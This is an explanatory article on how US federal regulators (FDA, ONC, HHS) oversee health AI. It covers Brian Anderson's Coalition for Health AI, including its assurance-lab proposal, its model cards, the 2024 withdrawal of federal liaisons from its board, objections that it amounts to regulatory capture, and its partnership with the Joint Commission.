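# Brian Anderson, the Coalition for Health AI and Federal Health Regulators

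## Who oversees health AI in the United States, and what CHAI is

Brian Anderson is a physician and the chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private nonprofit that writes voluntary standards for artificial intelligence in medicine. Its members are health systems, technology companies, startups and patient groups, and it has no legal powers. Federal authority over medical AI belongs mainly to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and two agencies inside it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) sets certification rules for the software hospitals use to keep patients' records. Together they oversee a good deal of medical AI, but hospitals are still responsible for much of the checking of the tools they buy.

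### What the FDA reviews

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a "device". For software that does, the agency can demand evidence before it goes on sale (except for the lowest-risk kinds), police the claims on its label and make the manufacturer report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA does not tell doctors and hospitals how to practise medicine with a product they have bought.

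Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the act took several kinds of medical software out of the device category, among them some clinical decision support, meaning programs that help a clinician to diagnose or treat. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four tests that such a program must pass to escape device regulation:

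1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body, such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
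4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth test is difficult for AI because the basis of a model's output can be hard to show. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm and what data it used. The agency also considers how urgent the decision is, because automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, gets worse when people don't have time to consider alternatives.

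Urgency alone can therefore determine whether the FDA regulates a program. Faruq and Deoras describe a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate it. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under active oversight. Strictly, even the longer-term version fails the third test, because it gives one specific answer rather than a list of options. Under its January 2026 guidance, however, the FDA declines to enforce the law against such programs where only one answer is clinically appropriate and the other tests are met. National Law Review pointed out that the guidance does not specify how the FDA will judge when only one answer is appropriate.

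FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the new guidance as a cut in unnecessary regulation. But the law firm Covington found in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

### What ONC made vendors disclose

ONC oversees health record software through a certification programme that its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) still calls voluntary. Vendors have good reason to apply because, as Healthcare Dive notes, certified software qualifies for incentives in federal programmes. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

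ONC used that reach to get information about AI to hospitals through a rule known as HTI-1, completed around the turn of 2024. The rule covers "predictive decision support interventions". ONC's *DSI Criterion Resource Guide* (2024) defines these as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that have derived relationships from training or example data. The definition includes sepsis alerts and scores for the risk that a patient will return to hospital after discharge.

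Since January 2025, vendors of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each such tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, these include who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patient population, its known risks, the data behind it, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. Vendors also had to apply risk management to the tools. Such a disclosure is usually called a model card, a short standard summary of an AI model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. The California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

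Like a nutrition label, the card only discloses information. HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could disclose that its model was mediocre and keep its certificate. ONC's *Decision support* explains that a record vendor must supply the attributes for any predictive tool it provides within its certified software, even if another company built the tool. The rule does not entitle a hospital to those attributes for a tool it buys separately and runs alongside its record system.

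The requirement is about to lapse. A successor rule, HTI-5, removes it with effect from December 28, 2026, the date confirmed in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. (Some documents from July 2024 onwards call ONC "ASTP" or "ASTP/ONC", after a reorganisation that made its head an assistant secretary for technology policy.)

### What is left to the parent department

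HHS does not issue a general licence for medical AI, but it has other powers that affect it. One is a federal nondiscrimination rule, which applies to health providers that take federal money and covers the software that guides their care. Another is Medicare funding, because hospitals rely on certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

The department has more power over vendors when it is the customer. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, has been running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Nonalgorithmic drew these figures from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained through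 a lawsuit. HHS has no comparable contract to enforce when a private hospital buys software.

### A sepsis alert, from vendor to ward

Suppose a hospital wants early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. A vendor offers a program that calculates a risk score from the vital signs and laboratory results in a patient's record and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold.

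The FDA regards this sepsis alarm as a device. Faruq and Deoras include a nearly identical product among their examples, software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and raises an alarm. It fails the third test because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because a clinician must act on the alarm quickly. The January 2026 guidance removed most of the wording that made urgency an automatic failure of the third test, but urgency still counts under the fourth, so the change makes little difference to a sepsis alarm. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that instead uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to offer the clinician a set of possible diagnoses to review and revise, provided it meets the remaining tests.

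Vendors make the first judgement about whether their software falls under FDA regulation. A hospital therefore has to ask whether the FDA has reviewed the particular sepsis alert on offer, because it cannot infer this from the agency's list of examples.

If the alert comes inside certified record software, the hospital can also consult the 31 attributes until December 28. They may show that the developer trained the model on patients unlike the hospital's. ONC found that clinicians rarely opened these cards during care. Some opponents of the repeal replied that the cards mainly served the people who buy software and oversee its safety, rather than bedside staff. Nonalgorithmic concludes that, for a predictive tool outside FDA review, the end of the disclosure rule leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum standard.

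The hospital is left to determine whether the alert works on its patients and whether the model still performs a year later, when the laboratory has changed its equipment and the patients have changed too. It also has to decide who responds to alerts at night and how high to set the threshold, since a low one will overwhelm nurses with false alarms. Checking a tool after a hospital has begun to use it is called post-deployment monitoring, and no general federal rule requires hospitals to do it. The manufacturer of a reviewed device must report serious injuries, but a case of sepsis that the software missed can look much like one that nobody could have caught.

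Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, asked Congress to close part of this gap. *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption* (Mello, 2025) proposes requiring healthcare organisations to show that they have a process for governing AI, and requiring developers to document and disclose key facts about their products. Mello also told Congress that the FDA has too little authority in some areas and burdens developers with an outdated framework in others.

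The number of health AI tools keeps growing. Mara Lederman, whose company Signal1 sells hospitals software for managing their AI, said in September 2025 that processes built for a pilot phase would not hold up as health systems went from 50 tools to 100 to 300. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is hard to dispute that so many more tools would strain those processes.

### Anderson and his coalition

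Anderson studied at Harvard College and Harvard Medical School, trained at Massachusetts General Hospital and practised in Greater Lawrence, Massachusetts, according to OECD's *Brian Anderson*. He was a family physician with low-income patients, then led the informatics division at athenahealth, a health software company, where he launched AI-based decision support. He next became chief digital health physician at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. There he led a team that helped to design and analyse health data systems for HHS and the FDA, among others. Milken Institute's *Brian Anderson*, a biography of the kind that speakers supply themselves, adds that he worked with the White House's COVID task force and served on committees in partnership with ONC. He therefore knew the federal regulators before he became CHAI's first chief executive in March 2024. Hughes (2026)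 interviewed him in that role in December 2026 for *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*.

Anderson helped to found CHAI while he was at MITRE. His biography and Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* give the founding year as 2021, while other accounts say 2022. CHAI took its present form in March 2024, when it relaunched as a nonprofit with a chief executive, a board and open membership. Anderson thanked MITRE at the time for "helping to invest in standing up CHAI".

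The first board drew heavily on large academic health systems. Healthcare Innovation's *Coalition for Health AI Names CEO, Directors, Advisory Boards* (2024) lists John Halamka of Mayo Clinic Platform as chair, with directors from Duke, Johns Hopkins and Stanford. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, had a seat, as did a venture capitalist and the head of a digital medicine society. Two federal officials, one from the FDA and one from ONC, held non-voting seats until July 2024. CHAI also had advisory boards for health systems, patients, industry, startups and government. Google and Microsoft executives co-chaired the industry board, and another Google executive co-chaired the patient board. In February 2025 the board of directors added Kyu Rhee, head of the national association of community health centres. CHAI's *Coalition for Health AI Announces New Board Member* (2025) presented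 his appointment as a voice for rural and underserved patients.

CHAI's membership has grown quickly, though the published figures do not all count the same thing. Before the relaunch, Anderson claimed more than 800 private organisations in slides for state legislators. The figure in March 2024 was over 1,300 member organisations, and CHAI's *Who we are* gives nearly 3,000. Orr-Ewing (2025), in slides as CHAI's director of strategy and policy, gave a figure of 5,000 "members", without saying whether these were organisations. By CHAI's own count, it has 218 health systems, but 75% of its members come from industry, and only about a quarter of those industry members are startups. CHAI calls itself a "public-private partnership", but Orr-Ewing also used the phrase "industry-led", which fits the membership figures better.

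Less is public about CHAI's funding. Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement obtained by Fierce Healthcare. One startup told the publication that it and some other startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, on undisclosed terms. This would give CHAI a financial stake in the sales of companies in the field it writes standards for.

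CHAI mainly produces consensus standards, which are voluntary rules or methods agreed on by the organisations that will use them. Workgroups of members draft the standards. CHAI (2026) reported that these groups had more than 1,000 active participants and met weekly or every two weeks. CHAI also has its own model card, which developers can fill in whether or not ONC requires one.

CHAI's most ambitious idea was the assurance lab, an independent body that would test a health AI model and report how it performs. CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of these labs in a medical journal at the end of 2023, and Anderson spoke of roughly 30, spread across the country's regions and populations. A project that CHAI announced in May 2025 shows how such testing might work. Two medical schools supplied patient data, stripped of identifying details, to a company called BeeKeeper AI, which could then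 run different vendors' heart failure algorithms on it inside a secure system. An assurance lab could have told the hospital, before it bought the sepsis alert, how the model performed on patients its developer had never seen. The network was never created, and Anderson has since called the concept a misstep.

CHAI cannot license a product, inspect a vendor, fine anyone or order a tool off the market, and Anderson rejects the description of it as "a quasi-regulatory entity or a gatekeeper". A consensus standard becomes binding only when, for example, a government writes it into a rule or a buyer writes it into a contract. CHAI has used its own agreements to similar effect. Companies that it vetted as partners for hospitals, including Signal1, had to accept CHAI's standards and build CHAI's products into their platforms.

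## Federal officials' part in CHAI and their withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 federal officials were so close to CHAI that its critics suspected the government meant to give it part of the regulator's job. The suspicion goes back to a paper published in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, online in December 2023 and in print in January 2024.

### The JAMA paper

Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, argued that many people were writing guidance on evaluating medical AI, but that there was a gap in applying it to actual models. The country had no publicly available, nationwide way to test a model objectively and keep assessing its effects on patient care. They proposed a network of assurance labs that would test models using methods the field had agreed on and circulate the reports widely. Hospitals and developers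 could use the reports to manage a model over time and across sites and populations.

The paper proposed a "public-private partnership" to support the network. Its abstract does not specify whether the government's part would be money, data, advice or a formal place for the labs in federal regulation. Troy Tazbaz, a co-author who directed the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, later said in an interview for Pink Sheet's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap* that the agency had no authority to regulate assurance labs. Developers might use a lab to check a model before submitting it to the FDA, but the labs were not part of the official process.

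Tazbaz and Micky Tripathi, the head of ONC, were the two federal officials among the paper's nine authors. Anderson was also an author, as were four people who took voting seats on CHAI's board a few months later. The paper described a plan that CHAI hoped to carry out. Co-writing a journal article does not commit an agency to anything, but a reader could easily have taken two senior regulators' authorship of this one as a sign of where federal policy was going.

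Anderson encouraged that reading to some extent. His CHAI slides for state legislators, *Ensuring Trustworthy AI in Health*, list ten "US Govt Partners", including HHS, the FDA, ONC and the White House science office. "Partner" was his label, and it can mean anything from an agency with a signed agreement to an official who occasionally joins a call.

### Seats on the board

When CHAI relaunched on March 4, 2024, Tazbaz and Tripathi took the two non-voting seats on its board, with the title of federal liaison. Six of the board's nine members had written the JAMA paper together. The two officials also co-chaired a Government Advisory Board, which had direct access to CHAI's directors and executives. Healthcare Innovation listed six more federal officials on it, from the veterans' health system, the Medicare agency, the disease control agency, a federal medical research agency, HHS's civil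 rights office and the White House science office. Michael Pencina of Duke, a CHAI co-founder and director, later said that Tazbaz and Tripathi had obtained the appropriate federal approval to serve.

The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, spoke at the launch the next day. In his prepared text, *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf* (2024), he congratulated Anderson and said the FDA was working with public and private partners on a framework for judging the risks and benefits of healthcare AI, because "this issue is too large to be contained within the FDA". He said the agency was considering an assurance lab network and an audit framework.

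Califf had a practical reason for wanting help. Manufacturers do most of the monitoring of traditional medical products, and the FDA oversees it, but he said it was unclear who could monitor AI models, whose accuracy changes over time, at the scale needed. Most health systems could not do it themselves because they lose track of patients after a hospital stay.

Fierce Healthcare reported that Califf also said the FDA would look to CHAI for an approach to regulating generative AI, which produces text or images. In his prepared text, he said only that he looked forward to "working with communities like CHAI to inform the Agency's thinking", which describes a source of advice. He may have gone further when he spoke. Califf also told the audience of hospitals and technology companies that he feared health systems would choose AI for its effect on their finances rather than on patients' health,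 and asked what would happen when the two conflicted.

### Objections in Congress

House Republicans raised the matter on May 22, 2024, at a hearing on the FDA's regulation of medical products. Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa asked whether the agency would outsource certification to CHAI. Fox reported in *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps* that she objected because Google and Microsoft were founding members and some of CHAI's leaders worked for Mayo Clinic, which she said had more than 200 AI deployments of its own. She saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to govern.

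Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that his staff dealt with CHAI as a federal liaison, as they did with other AI coalitions, and did not use it to review applications. They had also told CHAI that it needed more members from the medical device industry. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* quotes him as adding that if CHAI produced something useful, "we may take it into consideration". But he also said that "they don't work for us, and we don't work for them."

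Shuren's other testimony that day made Miller-Meeks's question look more reasonable. He told the subcommittee that the FDA had authorised about 900 AI devices, that the number of products was about to "skyrocket" and that the agency would never have the staff and money to review them all. The existing framework, built around hardware, did not suit generative AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Provides Updates to Congress on FDORA, User Fee Implementation* (2024), he wanted a model that relied more on monitoring products already in use and included third-party certification. So the FDA did want outside bodies to certify AI, and CHAI was an obvious candidate. But Shuren also said that this "would require help from Congress", so on his account the FDA could not have handed the job to CHAI on its own.

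In June 2024 Anderson described a similar division of labour, with three layers of oversight: government regulation at the top, CHAI's assurance labs in the middle, and each health system's own checks on the tools it uses (*Health privacy bill faces GOP opposition*, 2024).

That did not satisfy the Republicans, who wrote to the FDA on June 18. *Lawmakers blast FDA for relationship to AI advocacy group* (Aguilar, 2024) reports that they saw a "clear conflict of interest" in the agency's relationship with CHAI because CHAI's members included large technology companies and health systems that incubate AI businesses. They asked what role the FDA had in the assurance labs and how the labs' work would differ from the agency's own device approvals. They supported the FDA's objectives but cautioned it against "outsourcing FDA equities" (the agency's responsibilities and interests) to bodies that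 did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance.

The FDA said such collaboration was regular practice and pointed to six digital health partnerships on its website. Pencina called the lawmakers' statement false and said that large technology companies had one vote in seven on the board. The March list supports his claim about the votes, since Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was the only director from such a company. The chair of the startup advisory board also had a vote, as did a director who had founded an AI company. The broader argument that large firms would gain most from CHAI's standards does not depend on the number of votes.

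### Why the liaisons left

Both liaisons had left the board by early July. Anderson announced their departure in a LinkedIn post, which *Federal officials withdrawal from health AI coalition*, in Becker's Hospital Review, dates to July 4. He wrote that CHAI "had to say goodbye" to its two "federal observers", said he appreciated their insights and promised to keep working closely with "our federal partners" on defining the labs. He gave no reason for the departures in the passage that the trade press quoted.

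On July 8, Tripathi and the FDA gave Fierce Healthcare different reasons for withdrawing. Tripathi had become HHS's chief AI officer and co-chair of its AI task force. He said he now worked formally across every agency in the department, which put him "into situations that could present conflicts", and that his leaving was "not a reflection at all on CHAI". An FDA spokesperson did not mention conflicts, saying the agency had decided to withdraw from the board because "there is no longer a need to engage at that level". Healthcare Dive obtained the same explanations.

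Tripathi's reason is plausible, but it doesn't explain why he saw no problem earlier. As head of ONC, he already oversaw the disclosure rule for AI in health record software, and CHAI already had technology companies as members. The FDA's reason is harder to assess because it is so general. The spokesperson did not say what had changed since March, when the agency evidently considered a seat worthwhile.

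In a July 2024 newsletter, CHAI told its members that both representatives had resigned "to avoid potential conflicts of interest with HHS efforts in AI". This was Tripathi's reason, which CHAI wrongly attributed to Tazbaz as well. Gizmodo made the same mistake in 2025, when it reported that both men had resigned "citing conflicts of interest".

In the newsletter, CHAI also told its members that ONC still supported the group's efforts and that ONC staff were active in the working groups. It added that the FDA had confirmed its "ongoing involvement" and was providing feedback. In its public statement, the FDA said it continued to contribute to best practices and standards, but did not say it would do so through CHAI.

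Anderson's post came barely two weeks after the Republicans' letter. Healthcare Dive noted the sequence but did not report that the letter had caused the officials to withdraw. Neither Tripathi nor the FDA mentioned the letter in explaining the withdrawal.

The evidence that the lawmakers' letter influenced the withdrawals is stronger for the FDA than for Tripathi. The lawmakers had written to the FDA, and about two weeks before announcing its withdrawal, the agency was still defending its ties to CHAI as routine. A wish to avoid further trouble with Congress would explain the change. But Shuren was already keeping his distance from CHAI in May, before the letter, and the FDA may have decided that it could follow CHAI's work without a seat. Tripathi had a new post that could explain his departure, and he kept promoting assurance labs afterward, which suggests that he had not turned against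 the idea. Without internal correspondence, one can say only that the letter may have influenced the FDA.

### What outlasted the exit

The labs remained part of HHS's plans. In September 2024 Tripathi described the department's AI strategy to Politico (2024) and said that "a key part of that is the idea of assurance labs". HHS's deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, spoke about them the same week at Datapalooza, a health research conference in Washington.

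Accounts of what Palm promised differ. Politico reported that HHS would publish an AI strategy by January and work on a safety plan "with assurance labs". Fierce Healthcare reported that the administration would launch a national network of labs, a much larger commitment. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant. As CHAI's chief executive, he would presumably have known if HHS had chosen CHAI to run a federal network.

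HHS also had other options. Late in 2024 the FDA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 medical centres, planned their own virtual lab, where public and private developers could test their tools on veterans' data kept apart from live hospital systems. The agencies expected to settle the details within six months, and CHAI expressed support, according to Mondaq. The lab would have done part of the work CHAI intended for its own network.

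Republicans kept pressing the issue after the liaisons left. Late in the year, four House members, including Miller-Meeks, wrote to Tripathi, as Fox reported in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They asked HHS to "walk back support" for CHAI's model and questioned whether ONC had the legal authority to create labs that would supplement the FDA's reviews. They were particularly troubled that the labs might charge fees and be made up of companies that compete with one another. They asked eleven questions and requested answers by December 20.

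HHS published its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health* on January 10, 2025, ten days before the administration left office. In the plan, which opens with a letter from Palm, HHS anticipated "the need for a public/private approach to quality assurance", given the number and variety of AI tools, and cited the JAMA paper. HHS added that it "may consider" whether rulemaking would be appropriate, for example to support nationwide public-private efforts to validate AI.

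CHAI has a modest place in the plan. HHS listed it under "other industry actions to date", next to a similar network called TRAIN, and noted that it had drafted a model card to match ONC's disclosure rule. One of HHS's own priorities was to explore ways to encourage independent audits by "certified entities free from conflict of interest". HHS did not name CHAI as one, and CHAI's critics would have said it could not qualify. The plan changed no legal requirements, as HHS stated in a disclaimer, and the American Hospital Association (2025) told its members that the plan had no immediate regulatory impact.

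### Endorsement and delegated power

To delegate power to a private body, an agency normally has to take a formal step, such as issuing a regulation, signing a contract or announcing that it will accept the body's certificate in place of its own review. Neither Califf's speech nor the HHS plan includes such a step for CHAI. Shuren testified that third-party certification needed help from Congress, and Tazbaz said that the FDA lacked authority even to regulate the labs. The leaders of HHS and the FDA went beyond what these documents support when they wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* in 2025 that the Biden administration had given CHAI "the power to regulate".

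The documents support a strong claim of endorsement. Two regulators helped to write the proposal for the labs and sat on the board of CHAI, which promoted them. The FDA's commissioner spoke at CHAI's launch, and HHS cited the proposal in its strategy. A startup deciding in 2024 whether to follow CHAI's methods could reasonably have guessed that those methods might one day appear in a federal rule, and might have joined for that reason alone. Speeches and board lists don't show how much informal influence CHAI had. Determining that would require the minutes of its board meetings, or correspondence showing whether agency staff used its drafts in their own work.

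## Anderson's case for private standards alongside regulation

Anderson argues that CHAI can fill gaps in federal oversight without taking any authority from the government. In his account, private standards would cover the tools and uses that federal regulators do not check, and regulators would be free to adopt or ignore those standards. He has made this case piecemeal, in interviews and talks from 2024 to 2026.

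### The steps of the argument

Many AI tools never reach the FDA, and according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*, the agency lacks the capability to assess the others in practice after authorising them. Anderson discussed the problem at a Politico event in 2025 with Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, and Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, neither of whom thought the FDA lacked legal authority over AI. If they are right, the agency mainly needs staff and better methods, which a government could supply. Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI* reports that Thomas Keane, head of ONC under the Trump administration, believes the administration can work out how to monitor AI after deployment.

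Anderson also says that a model may perform well in one hospital and badly in another. On a podcast from the journal Health Affairs (2025), he compared using an AI tool on patients unlike those in its training data to using a child's stethoscope on an adult. He said doctors should ask whether the developer trained the model on patients like theirs, and how it performs now rather than when the hospital bought it three years ago. He acknowledged that many doctors have neither the time nor the training to ask.

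Research on sepsis alerts gives him some support. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan had studied a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplied software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems. The model sorted patients correctly by their risk of sepsis 63% of the time, much worse than Epic's information sheet indicated. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test of a proprietary sepsis program. When researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, it did no better than a coin toss. The program may have been picking up doctors' own suspicions, since a doctor who orders a test for sepsis already suspects it. These results strongly support independent testing but are weaker evidence that performance varies between hospitals, and Anderson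 himself told Fierce Healthcare that there was "a real lack of understanding" of how models perform locally.

He also argues that hospitals need this information because they carry the risk. He told Gizmodo that the "ultimate liable party" is the doctor and the health system, not the vendor. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, makes the narrower claim that health systems have ethical and legal obligations to identify and manage risks to patients. Those obligations do not by themselves free the vendor from liability.

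Anderson concludes that buyers and developers should agree on what to disclose and what to measure, and that their work should inform regulators. "The government decides on policy and regulation," he told Gizmodo, and CHAI will adapt. On the podcast, however, he welcomed "self regulatory" guardrails from the private sector as an alternative to top-down rules. Standards that replace federal rules do not complement them, so the two positions are consistent only if CHAI works out technical details, such as how to measure a sepsis alert, and the government decides whether anyone must follow them.

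### How the labs would have worked

Anderson's first practical proposal was the network of assurance labs that he and his co-authors had described in JAMA. In a March 2024 talk, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*, he compared the labs to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, and to the car ratings in Consumer Reports. About 30 labs would evaluate models by the same method. CHAI would make the report cards public, including results for small and underserved patient groups.

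CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* sets out how CHAI would certify labs against ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, partly to ensure that they had no commercial conflicts of interest. The labs would follow FDA guidance on real-world data when assembling test sets. They would check a model's accuracy and bias, simulate its use in a hospital and keep monitoring it after deployment. Hospitals would still have to validate models on their own patients, though CHAI expected the labs to be particularly useful to rural clinics that lacked the expertise to do so.

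Anderson argued that testing on past patient data would cost less than clinical trials at several hospitals. Shamim Nemati of the University of California San Diego preferred such trials, under government regulation. Past records can show whether a sepsis model would have flagged the right patients, but not whether nurses would have acted on the alerts or whether more patients would have survived. CHAI's plan also included tests in working clinics, which would presumably have reduced the savings.

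Keeping the labs independent was a harder problem. John Halamka, CHAI's chair, expected major universities to host them, and some universities develop AI themselves or with technology companies. In Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, Anderson said a lab should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendor whose model it was validating. That rule would stop a university from judging its business partner's product, but not a product that competed with its own. CHAI's promise of labs free of "any" commercial conflict would have covered both cases if CHAI had enforced it strictly.

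In October 2024 about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss the plan. According to Fierce Healthcare, they were still asking how labs would disclose conflicts, who would pay for the testing and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Anderson was then telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year, down from the roughly 30 he had expected in March. His statements are good evidence of what he wanted the labs to do, but not of how close CHAI was to opening them. CHAI later dropped the plan.

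### What the model card discloses

The model card, which developers fill in themselves, is a more modest tool and has lasted longer. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* has fields for test results on matters such as fairness and safety, a description of the test data, and a justification of the method. Anderson told Healthcare IT News, in *CHAI launches open-source healthcare AI nutrition label model card*, that the card would start a conversation between customer and vendor, who would otherwise rely on "a PowerPoint slide" and anecdotes. He also said that parts of it went beyond HTI-1, ONC's disclosure rule.

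A vendor has to give only a high-level account of its data and methods and can keep the detailed training data secret. Anderson says no company has to reveal its intellectual property. In CHAI's working groups, vendors and customers settled on the minimum disclosure both could accept. That disclosure does not let a hospital check the vendor's accuracy figures, which is a serious limitation given how far Epic's information sheet was from Singh's results.

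CHAI also does little to verify the cards. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* describes a mostly automated review that returns incomplete cards to the vendor. Yet in its report on post-deployment monitoring, Fierce Healthcare called a registry listing a CHAI "stamp of approval" for vendors that fill in the card correctly. A hospital buyer could easily mistake the listing for approval of the model.

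### A registry of local results

In 2025 Anderson announced an addition to the registry that would have made up for some of this. Health systems would use the same metrics to report how a model performed on their own patients, so others could make an "apples to apples comparison". Eleven founding systems, including the Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser Permanente, were to choose the metrics through CHAI's working groups. A hospital in Santa Fe could then look for results from similar hospitals instead of relying on a test on patients in Boston.

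This is the best fit among Anderson's three instruments for his argument about local variation, but it depends on hospitals to produce the results. Califf said in late 2024 that he did not know of a single US health system capable of the validation that AI needs. Anderson has acknowledged part of the difficulty, saying on the Health Affairs podcast that some rural hospitals and community clinics may not have even one full-time IT employee. CHAI was still considering how to include monitoring results when he announced the addition. Vendors can submit a product through CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, a page on the registry's current site, where readers can also open published cards containing the vendors' own descriptions of performance and risks.

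### The capture objection

Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected to the labs within days of CHAI's relaunch. She told Reader (2024) that several of the organisations that would review AI ran their own AI incubators, whose products could compete directly with the ones under review. Rep. Mariannette Miller-Meeks made a similar complaint about the Mayo Clinic at the House hearing that May, saying the arrangement did not "pass the smell test". In 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, said he had heard concerns from industry that startups felt they needed to join CHAI. He said nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors or to people "entangled with their competitors".

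These critics have interests of their own. Yoo's firm invests in startups that would have faced the reviews, and O'Neill was passing on complaints from companies he did not name. But a startup has good reason to worry if a rival will see its product and help decide whether hospitals trust it. The end of the labs removed the most direct form of that conflict, but the pressure to join remains because large members can still shape the standards hospitals use to choose what to buy.

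Pencina, one of CHAI's leaders, replied that large technology companies held only one of the seven board votes. This does not address Yoo's point, which was about the institutions that would run the labs. Directors from Mayo, Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins held four of the votes.

Anderson told Gizmodo that about 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were startups, outnumbering the large technology companies, and each company gets only one seat in a working group. But large companies had more access than a startup with one seat. Gizmodo reported that founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had a guaranteed seat on an advisory board that reports to the directors. Researchers from large companies also led working groups. Amazon and Microsoft have since left CHAI.

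Anderson's membership figures also need some caution. In March 2024 he told Reader that more than 600 health systems had signed up, but CHAI's later count was 218. He may have included organisations that had expressed interest without becoming members. Even an exact count would not show whose views prevail in the working groups. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which proposals startups opposed and whether the groups adopted them anyway.

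Anderson responds to concerns about pressure to join CHAI by saying that startups come to learn what their customers want, which he calls "Business 101". In 2024 he told small companies that wanted a say in the standards to become members. Both answers make commercial sense, but they suggest that companies that stay out are at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is smaller because any developer can use the model card for free, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* reported. A startup can give a hospital the card it asks for without joining CHAI, though it will have had no part in deciding what the card contains.

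In the Washington Examiner, O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary welcomed groups that suggest best practices and told CHAI to "focus on advising and educating". Anderson says that this is what CHAI does. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how much power CHAI's advice has in practice, which is hard to judge because CHAI works with a hospital accreditor.

### When an accreditor takes up the standard

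The Joint Commission is a private nonprofit that inspects and accredits hospitals, which can use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare. In June 2025, it and CHAI agreed to develop AI guidance and a certification programme. The Joint Commission (2025) said the guidance would reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes. Anderson said the partnership would let CHAI help these organisations on a scale it had never achieved before.

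The first joint guidance came out that September. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements, including governance, patient privacy, data security and ongoing quality checks. The guidance was voluntary, but National Law Review expected it to inform future accreditation. If the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, hospitals that did not follow it would risk losing their accreditation. CHAI would then have helped write a rule that most hospitals could not realistically ignore, without any decision by Congress or HHS.

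That has not happened so far. The certification that the Joint Commission launched in June 2026 is voluntary and separate from accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. It covers how an organisation manages AI and does not approve individual products. CHAI was also not the only outside influence. The Joint Commission convened more than 20 coalitions and groups before it issued the 2025 guidance, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026).

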